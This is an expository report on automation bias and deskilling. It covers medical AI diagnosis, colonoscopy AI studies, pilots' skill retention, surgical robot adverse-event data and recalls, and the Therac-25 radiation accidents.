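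When the AI saw a clinician's diagnoses before giving its own, it often repeated them despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If an AI has already seen the doctor's answer, its agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Hospitals could avoid this problem by having the software produce its diagnosis before it receives the doctor's, but display it only after the doctor has submitted one.

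Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also remove the time saved by using AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers took an average of 179 seconds per scan alone and 136 with AI. A reader who must first read the scan unaided loses those 43 seconds, or about 36 minutes over 50 scans, and then needs more time to consider the AI's answer. The similar final accuracy in Xu's experiment suggests that people who decided first did not, on balance, reject much more correct advice.

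### Showing trainees the machine's errors

People might rely on a machine more sensibly if they saw it fail during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. The run of correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's experiment may therefore have made the radiologists too trusting.

The evidence that training reduces over-reliance is mostly indirect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice misled doctors despite their training. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

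Seeing errors can also make people distrust a machine altogether, as many of the Australian cadets did. If a course shows trainees many more errors than they will meet at work, they could come to distrust a program that is usually right and ignore much of its good advice.

Teaching people which cases a machine handles badly should work better. Xu and colleagues found that their AI tended to do better than people when signs of disease were subtle, and worse when a photograph contained atypical or unexpected features. A doctor who knew this would have a reason to overrule the AI on some photographs and defer to it on others. But the researchers drew the pattern from selected examples and did not test whether teaching it improves decisions. Such training would take hours but add little time per patient. Instructors would have to repeat it whenever an update changed the program's weaknesses.

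### Adding a second human reader

In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students followed as much wrong advice as students working alone, but both members of each pair saw the same automated aid. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge a case independently and a second person settles any disagreement. It uses data from earlier experiments, including one in which 37 dermatologists assessed skin lesions, and finds that combining independent judgements is more accurate than giving people AI advice.

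The benefit depends on how accurate the AI is. Let each doctor be right with probability p and the program with probability r, with all errors independent. The doctors rightly outvote the program when both are right and it is wrong, with probability (1 − r)p². They wrongly outvote it when both are wrong and it is right, with probability r(1 − p)². The three together therefore do better than the program alone only if

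r / (1 − r) < (p / (1 − p))²

If two doctors are each right 72% of the time, letting them outvote the program improves accuracy only when the program is right less than about 87% of the time. With a program that is right 83% of the time, the doctors correct it in 88 of 1,000 cases and wrongly outvote it in 65, which raises accuracy to 85.3%. With a program that is right 90% of the time, accuracy falls to 88.1%. Doctors who tend to make the same mistakes would help less.

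Second readings also take a lot of staff time. In the example with the 83% program, the first doctor and the program disagree in 355 of 1,000 cases, and each of those cases needs another doctor. Xu and colleagues propose seeking a second opinion only when an AI's suggestion significantly changes the doctor's initial assessment. This would need fewer readers and would target the moment when over-reliance does harm, but they did not test the idea.

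### Which remedies improve discrimination

People can tell good advice from bad only if they have some evidence about the case at hand. Independent second readers provide that evidence, and so can step-by-step reasoning that a specialist can check. These two methods seem most likely to help people make that distinction, though second readers are expensive and may do harm when the machine is much more accurate than they are. Qazi's coloured signals probably help too, at least with planted errors. Prompts at points of disagreement are promising, but Liu and Wu's groups had only 24 doctors each, so other researchers need to repeat the result.

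General disclaimers and unselective exposure to errors mostly lower reliance, while written explanations raised it among the public. Having people decide first and assigning sole responsibility did not improve final accuracy in the experiments described here. These two measures may still help people who are neglecting good evidence in front of them, as Skitka's students neglected their gauges.

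## Studies of lost skill after long use of automation

Independent second readers and checkable explanations protect patients only if people can still judge a case for themselves. Deskilling is the loss of that ability through lack of practice during long reliance on a machine. People can also do worse without a machine for other reasons. A trainee may never have learned the skill because the machine did that part of the work from the start, or a person may pay less attention while expecting the machine to help.

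A single test without the machine can't show whether someone performs poorly because they were inattentive, their skill has faded, or they never learned it. Someone who was merely inattentive should recover almost at once when the machine is gone, while a faded skill should return gradually with practice. A trainee who never learned the skill will need teaching.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

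During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence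 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors may also have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. The study excluded doctors who worked in only one period, which rules out new recruits as the cause of the fall in detection, but not changes in support staff or in which doctors examined which patients.

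The known differences between patients explain little of the drop in adenoma detection. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second group. However, the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, so they could not fully adjust for the reason for the visit.

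In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without AI, or because the doctors had lost skill and AI made up for about half of the loss.

The fall also varied widely. One centre's rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while another's barely changed. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, but for the 14 men it fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. Doctors and centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have more ordinary rates in the next, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at the best centres.

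*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per examination still fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. Advanced growths were so rare that a fall of a fifth could easily have gone unnoticed.

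### Later studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

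| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but three of the seven, all with fairly low rates, did only 56 of that group's 476 final examinations. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of examinations before AI and 38.8% after it, almost no gain. They had also gained more than a year of experience in between, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

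The Norwegian result could be consistent with the Polish one, because its margin of error includes a fall of roughly five points for experienced doctors. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Timing may also matter, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would look more like a habit of inattention than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and doctors might carry this habit into examinations without it.

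A Japanese study counts against this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, AI remained in use alongside ordinary examinations, but detection without it did not decline. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the study covered one centre, had no separate group of beginners, and some of its researchers had helped develop the software. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have offset some loss of skill.

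Experienced doctors may lose some skill soon after they start using AI, but one before-and-after study is weak evidence of this, and nobody has shown a lasting loss. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Learning with the machine from the start

Trainees are at greater risk because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI helped these doctors find more adenomas while they used it, but the review does not show whether training with AI makes them better or worse at working without it.

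Experiments outside medicine give mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used it did worse on three further problems and gave up more readily. The session was probably too short for their skills to fade, and people who suddenly lose a helper may just try less hard. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no evidence that access to an AI assistant harmed learners' later work. Feedback that encouraged learners to think about how they used the assistant led them to request fewer complete answers and do better alone. A trainee who attempts each case before looking at the machine's answer may therefore learn more than one who copies it.

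### Pilots' hands and pilots' judgement

Airlines have had decades longer than hospitals to observe how automation affects skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. Most still controlled the aircraft well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that guides manual flying switched off.

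The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing if they could not see the runway. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

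The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced faults. When one altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots did not check the others and strayed from their assigned altitude. In another test, every airspeed indicator gave false readings, the kind of failure that preceded the crash of Air France 447. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

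Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep their thinking skills by following what the automation is doing. This is plausible, but an inattentive pilot might do badly even without years of using automation. The experiment also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

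Pilots' hand control also fades, but detecting this takes finer measurement. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected pilots flew a landing approach by hand, and long-haul pilots followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul ones. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Casner counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, so the two results are compatible. Long-haul crews use automation heavily but also make fewer flights, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from that of flying less often.

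*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a US government study of 24 pilots, looked at the effects of time away from flying altogether. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight computer work seemed especially likely to fade, so pilots may need practice with automation as well as without it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade-press report, describes airline policies that restrict manual flying and pilots who avoid it for fear that data-monitoring systems will flag their mistakes.

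### Surgeons who learned on robots

Heavy bleeding, scar tissue or a fault in the robot can force a surgeon to convert from robotic to open surgery, which means removing the instruments and operating through a large cut. Since a teleoperated robot leaves the decisions to the surgeon, the main concern is whether the surgeon has the hand skills for open surgery, such as finding and clamping a bleeding vessel by touch.

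Older surgeons who learned open surgery before using robots resemble Casner's pilots, who had mostly kept their well-learned hand skills. Younger surgeons trained mainly on robots may never have had the hand skills for open surgery. But the evidence from pilots and endoscopists is indirect and can't show how often a lack of these skills harms patients.

Researchers could test the effect of open-surgery experience more fairly by giving surgeons with different amounts of it the same simulated emergency and measuring how quickly they control the bleeding. Repeating the test after a short course would show how easily those who did badly could catch up. Comparing patients whose operations were converted to open surgery would be misleading, because surgeons tend to convert in the hardest cases, and a less experienced surgeon may call in a colleague.

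### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral judgement also needs practice. Rules tell a soldier not to attack civilians or anyone who is surrendering, but the soldier still has to recognise a hesitant gesture as surrender, or see that a lawful attack would be cruel. Vallor draws on Aristotle to argue that people learn to do this by making such judgements repeatedly and reflecting on them. If machines take over these judgements, soldiers lose the practice and may become worse at judging or never learn to judge well, which Vallor calls moral deskilling.

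Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that commanders who habitually defer to AI when choosing targets may weaken their own judgement, even if the AI makes better decisions. They do not oppose using AI, and accept that a commander who routinely ignores a useful tool may lack prudence.

The argument depends on how much practice soldiers would otherwise get. Many rarely or never decide whether to kill anyone, so they must learn moral judgement mostly from training, exercises and ordinary life, which targeting software need not affect. Practice can also fail to improve judgement, since an officer who approves strikes every day but seldom learns who died may only get faster at approving them. But if moral judgement is more like the pilots' thinking skills than their manual flying, it may fade quickly without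 use.

Ringquist and Thompson reason from Aristotle and offer no measurements, and the experiments with cadets were far too short to reveal gradual loss of skill. Researchers could test for such loss by randomly assigning officers to several months of targeting exercises with or without AI recommendations. Before and after, all of them would judge comparable scenarios without AI, some containing a detail that should stop an attack, such as a wounded fighter or a school missing from the briefing. Researchers would record whether officers noticed the detail, whether they asked for more information, and what they decided. Testing everyone again a few months after the AI group stopped using it would help separate lost skill from temporary inattention. New officers would need their own comparison, since they may have little skill to lose.

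Records from real operations would be a poor substitute for an experiment. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* warns that clinicians may get more help from AI on harder cases, so heavy use could be correlated with poor later performance without causing it. The same would apply to officers. Scoring moral judgement is also harder than counting adenomas, so a first experiment should use cases on which military lawyers agree.

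### When losing a skill may be acceptable

In a reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI may be reallocating their skills. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for growths could spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

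The break-even formula from the experiments with doctors, L / (G + L), also gives a rough estimate of how often colonoscopy software must be available for its benefit to outweigh the loss of skill. G is the rise in detection when AI is on, and L is the fall caused by past use when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the Polish loss of 6.0 points is real, the threshold is 43%. But they suspect that doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost skill, which would exaggerate the benefit. If the true gain over doctors who had never used AI is only 2.1 points, the threshold rises to 74%.

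Average results are not enough to judge a machine by when its failures come at the worst moments. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy if its software breaks down, but a flight crew that loses its airspeed readings has to keep flying without them. The fallback has to be ready in the time available and must not fail for the same reason as the machine. A backup program on the same hospital network won't help if the network goes down, and a colleague who trained on the same software may have lost the same skill.

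People must also recognise when they need the fallback. An outage is obvious, but software gives no sign of failure when it misses a tumour. Hospitals therefore have to keep doctors skilled enough to detect errors, even if they let them lose some of the skill needed to work alone. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits would also show whether doctors make good use of the attention that AI frees. In Casner's study, pilots spent 20% of their time thinking about things unrelated to the flight when the autopilot was flying, and 7% when they flew without automated guidance.

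These conditions are hardest to meet for decisions to kill. A commander's moral judgement is often the fallback when targeting software makes a mistake, and a wrongful strike cannot be undone. If a person also has a duty to weigh the deaths of bystanders, someone must still be able to weigh them well, even when the software becomes more accurate.

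## Injury reports and recalls for surgical robots and AI surgical tools

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has received tens of thousands of reports about surgical robots. The reports are detailed enough to show how the robots fail, but they are much less useful for working out how often failures harm patients or whether surgeons relied on the robots too much.

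### How a da Vinci operation works and what goes wrong

Most of the reports discussed here concern the da Vinci, a teleoperated robot made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) describes a console for the surgeon, a cart for the vision equipment and a four-armed cart at the operating table. One arm holds the camera and the others hold up to three instruments, which enter the body through small cuts. Some instruments carry an electric current to cut tissue or seal blood vessels. A colleague at the bedside changes the instruments and can follow the operation on a separate monitor.

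In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used software to sort 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013 and checked the results by hand. They found five main kinds of malfunction.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injury reports | Death reports | Team switched to another technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 2.4% |
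| Sparks from an instrument, or a damaged tip cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Unintended operation of an instrument | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 8.6% |
| System error | 536 | 23 | 1 | 61.6% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 52.7% |

Some reports described more than one malfunction. "Unintended operation" includes instruments that moved without the surgeon's command, would not work or were not recognised by the robot. The number of reports that describe a robot moving by itself is therefore far below 1,078.

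The malfunctions that most often stopped an operation differed from those that most often came with an injury. Sparks can burn nearby tissue, and 17% of reports of sparks involved an injury, but the team rarely had to give up the robot. System errors less often came with an injury but more often forced the team to give up the robot. The robot's safety checks raise these errors when they detect a fault, so in many cases a protective mechanism worked and the patient lost time.

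When surgical teams cannot clear a fault, they can restart the robot, convert to open surgery or to keyhole surgery by hand, or stop and reschedule the operation. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 334 reports of restarts, 780 of conversions and 270 of rescheduling, and some operations involved more than one. Teams found about 11% of malfunctions before the operation began, when stopping does the least harm.

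Intuitive's *Safety Information* warns that conversion can mean a longer operation, more time under anaesthesia and more complications. A surgeon therefore has a reason to persist with a faulty robot, and sometimes persists too long. In one heart or lung operation that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, an electronic part failed and the robot raised an error that a restart could not clear. The surgeon worked the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that holds the body cavity open leaked away, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues blame the broken part, poor training for such faults and possibly the surgeon's decision.

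### How far surgical autonomy has come

In experiments, robots have performed parts of soft-tissue operations by themselves. In 2022 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had sewn together the cut ends of bowel in living pigs under human supervision. In 2025 another team there reported that a robot trained on videos of surgery had clipped and cut the vessels and ducts of eight gallbladders from dead pigs without a person's help. The second experiment left out two of the main difficulties of real surgery, because dead tissue does not bleed or move with breathing.

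Autonomy in operations on patients is much narrower. Robots that mill bone to a surgeon-approved plan have existed since the 1990s, but bone keeps its shape and a clamp can hold it still. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), an FDA official's presentation, gives two examples of machine-learning products for soft tissue. Moon Surgical's Maestro recognises instruments in the picture and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred. A feature of Covidien's Touch Surgery software marks where on the screen an instrument went out of view. Neither product cuts anything, and a surgeon can usually see at once if the camera has followed the wrong instrument.

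That would change if a robot cut tissue by itself. Agler warns that such a machine could complete an error before anyone could stop it. The risks she lists also include automation bias and operators losing track of the patient's condition because they have less to do. In September 2026, the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling a surgical robot (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It covers topics such as software, cybersecurity, training and the delay between the surgeon's hand moving and the instrument responding. The FDA also scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December on autonomous and remotely controlled surgical robots.

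### What the adverse event database records

The FDA publishes adverse event reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Each entry gives the device, the date, a category (death, injury, malfunction or other), a written description and often the manufacturer's comments. About 98% of the robot reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied came from manufacturers and distributors, which have the most to lose from such reports.

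Many malfunctions never reach the database. The reports to 2013 amount to 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations, whereas hospitals that published their own records had found an average of 3 per 100. If the hospitals' figure applied everywhere, American operations had about 52,000 malfunctions in those years, and the FDA received reports of about 15% of them. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) suggests a smaller gap. It combined 25 studies covering 3.3 million procedures and found 1.0 malfunction per 100, which would mean nearly half were reported. But single hospitals seldom have records on that scale, so some of the 25 studies probably drew on regulators' reports and missed the same events. Hospitals may also count small faults that no manufacturer would report.

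Publicity affects the number of reports too. The FDA received 58 of the 144 death reports and 938 of the 1,391 injury reports in 2013. Early that year the press and the FDA had raised concerns about robotic surgery, and patients were suing. But Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the rate of injuries and deaths, counted by the date of the operation, had stayed roughly constant since 2007, so many of the 2013 reports evidently described operations from earlier years.

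Even a complete count of deaths would leave their causes uncertain. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports made before 2013. The reporters attributed 43 deaths to the ordinary risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's health or history and 6 to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The remaining 27 reports gave no usable cause. At least 64 of the patients died after the operation, many from infection or heavy bleeding, which also kill patients after conventional surgery. By contrast, 254 of the 410 injury reports involved a malfunction.

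The database is especially poor at capturing harm from over-reliance. Alemzadeh and colleagues note that people are less likely to report an event if no device failed. If a surgeon cuts a vessel after relying on a misleading image, the injury will look like an ordinary complication of surgery unless somebody recognises that the image was at fault and tells the manufacturer or the FDA.

### Deaths and injuries per 100,000 operations

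American surgeons performed about 1,745,000 robotic procedures from 2000 to 2013, so the rate of reported deaths was

144 / 1,745,000 = 8.3 per 100,000

or about one in 12,000. This is the rate at which somebody reported a death in connection with a robot, whatever the cause. Only five of the 144 reports also described a malfunction, which is 0.3 per 100,000. The true rate of deaths from malfunction may be higher, because some reports gave no details and some deaths went unreported, but 8.3 is not an estimate of it.

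*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) reviewed 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025. The table compares its rates with those calculated from Alemzadeh's counts.

| Reports per 100,000 procedures | 2000–2013 (1.7 million procedures) | 2015–June 2025 (15.9 million procedures) |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 609 | 420.1 |
| Injuries | 79.7 | 55.2 |
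| Deaths | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| Conversions | 44.7 | 21.8 |
| Operations abandoned or rescheduled | 15.5 | 2.1 |

Every rate is lower in the later period, perhaps partly because robots improved and surgeons had more practice. But the 15.9 million procedures probably include operations outside the United States, where hospitals have less reason to report to an American regulator. If only two-thirds of the procedures were American and all the reports came from those, the death rate would be about 4.7 instead of 3.1. Surgeons may also have begun to use robots for safer operations. From 2007 to 2013, there were 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000 in a group made up mainly of chest, head and neck surgery, and 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. At those rates, a hospital where the riskier group made up a fifth of robotic operations would have about 15 reported deaths per 100,000, even if its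 robots and surgeons were as good as anyone else's.

The same problem affects comparisons between robots. Hsieh and Huang found that reported injuries were 29.9 times as frequent, and reported deaths 6.2 times as frequent, with the da Vinci SP, which works through a single cut, as with the more common X and Xi models. If the SP were 30 times as dangerous, one might expect a larger excess of deaths. Surgeons and the manufacturer may be reporting smaller injuries with a newer machine, or surgeons may be using it on different patients. A sixfold difference in reported deaths still deserves a proper study, and Hsieh and Huang call for registries that follow every patient from the start.

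### Robots and conventional surgery

None of these rates can show whether robotic surgery is safer than conventional surgery. The database collects reports about devices, so it usually has no entry when a patient bleeds to death after a conventional operation. Surgeons may also choose the robot for healthier patients or for more difficult operations, and either choice would distort a comparison.

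Unlike injury reports, randomised trials assign patients to a technique by chance and count every complication. In ROLARR (Jayne and colleagues, 2017), 471 people with rectal cancer had either robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons converted to open surgery in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance, and complication rates were similar. In REAL, a larger Chinese trial in rectal cancer (Feng and colleagues, 2022), complications of at least moderate severity followed 16.2% of robotic operations and 23.1% of ordinary keyhole ones. The surgeons in REAL were very experienced with robots, which may explain the better result and makes it a poor guide for a hospital that has just bought one.

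Together, the trials suggest that robotic surgery for rectal cancer is at least as safe as keyhole surgery when experienced surgeons perform it. But they are too small to measure the rarest failures. If malfunctions killed one patient in 10,000, a trial with 600 robotic patients would have about a 94% chance of seeing no such death. Adverse event reports are useful for finding these failures because a single well-described case can reveal a fault that a trial would miss.

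### The TruDi sinus navigation system

Surgeons may act on what a navigation system shows them, so it raises the question of over-reliance more directly than a teleoperated robot does. TruDi, one such system, shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, close to the brain and the arteries that supply it. In 2021 its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. According to the company, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

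In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), Reuters compared reports about TruDi from before and after AI was added to it. The FDA received seven malfunction reports and one injury report in the roughly three years before the change. Between late 2021 and November 2025 it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

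Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Reuters could not verify the patients' allegations.

TruDi reports rose from about 2.7 a year to at least 24, roughly a ninefold increase. Without the number of operations, this increase is weak evidence about safety. If surgeons used TruDi in 2,000 operations a year before the change and 18,000 after it, the rate of reports per operation would have stayed the same. If they only doubled their use, the rate would have more than quadrupled. Reporting habits may also have changed, especially once patients began to sue, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

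The alleged error, a false reading of an instrument's position, is more troubling than the number of reports. TruDi's main function is to show where instruments are, and a surgeon who cannot see an artery has little else to go by. But TruDi already tracked instruments before it had AI, and the features that Acclarent advertised identify anatomy and plan routes. A false position could come from the tracking, from a poor match between the scan and the patient's head, or from the new software. To find the cause, investigators would need the system's logs and the camera recordings from each operation. They could then check whether the display was wrong and whether the surgeon had other evidence that contradicted it. The injury would point to automation bias, rather than reasonable trust in a faulty instrument, only if both were true.

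Reports about other AI devices are just as hard to interpret. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but the number that mentioned software, algorithms or programming was much smaller, at least 115. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed these and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that some of the other incidents involved the display of data. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion because the company declined to explain each incident in full.

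### Recalls

A recall is better evidence of a defect than an adverse event report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs fixing. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices, most of them not surgical, with the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, but they counted a recall once for every device it covered, so one defect could be counted several times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the 182.

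Some 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the share for all devices that reached the market by the same route. Part of the difference is due to timing, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, while the comparison figure came from devices authorised between 2008 and 2017. But Lee and colleagues also estimated the risk in a way that allows for short follow-up, and it was still highest in the first year. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in that year, a further 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. Most devices had no recall.

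Most AI devices reach the American market without a trial on patients, because manufacturers need only show the FDA that a device is similar enough to one already on sale. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also sell more units and look harder for faults, in which case some of their recalls reflect better monitoring.

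Manufacturers often correct a recalled product on site instead of taking it back to the factory. In December 2025 Intuitive told hospitals that 47 da Vinci 5 consoles had viewer displays with outdated firmware, the built-in software that runs them. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026), one of the two displays could fail, and the surgeon would lose depth perception. If both failed, the surgeon would see nothing while the instruments stayed active, and the robot would not stop them.

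Intuitive told surgeons that they could halt the instruments by taking their head out of the viewer, or lock the arms with the emergency stop. The person at the bedside should then use the external monitor to move the instruments to a safe place before anyone restarted the robot. Hospitals were not to begin another operation on a console with a display fault until Intuitive had repaired it, and engineers would visit to update the firmware. Surgeons could not rely on the robot to stop by itself whenever the picture failed, and before the notice they had little reason to suspect this.

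Other defects require taking the product out of use. In March 2026 Intuitive told hospitals to stop using one type of staple cartridge for the da Vinci, after reports of one death and four serious injuries. The stapler closes a blood vessel and cuts it in one action. FDA's *Surgical Stapler Reload Recall* explains that the robot had signalled a completed firing when the line of staples was incomplete, so the cut vessel could bleed. The FDA put this recall in its most serious class. The vessel has already been cut by the time a surgeon can inspect the staples, so inspection could only help the surgeon react faster.

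Safety checks on surgical robots can also fail. In 2022 Intuitive introduced a test to find robot arms in which a bent screw might eventually break. In November 2025 it told hospitals to stop using certain robots because, according to the FDA record, the test had not shown service technicians whether an arm had passed or failed. As a result, arms that failed the test had stayed in use. The recall covered 219 units in 17 countries, and Intuitive attributed it to a software error.

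## Accident investigations where people trusted or overrode a machine

Injury reports seldom record what a surgeon saw on the screen or believed about it. Accident investigators try to find this out by comparing a machine's recordings with what witnesses remember. In five accidents between 1985 and 2018, some people trusted a machine that was wrong, some failed to use one that was right, and some did both within a few minutes.

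### Radiation overdoses from the Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which made the beam dangerous if the target was out of place. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to guard against mistakes. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

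*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses, three of them fatal, at four clinics. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electrons. She made the change within the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets, and the software missed part of it. The turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

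The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose of 6 units, although the operator had requested 202. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the patient received a second burst as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died five months later.

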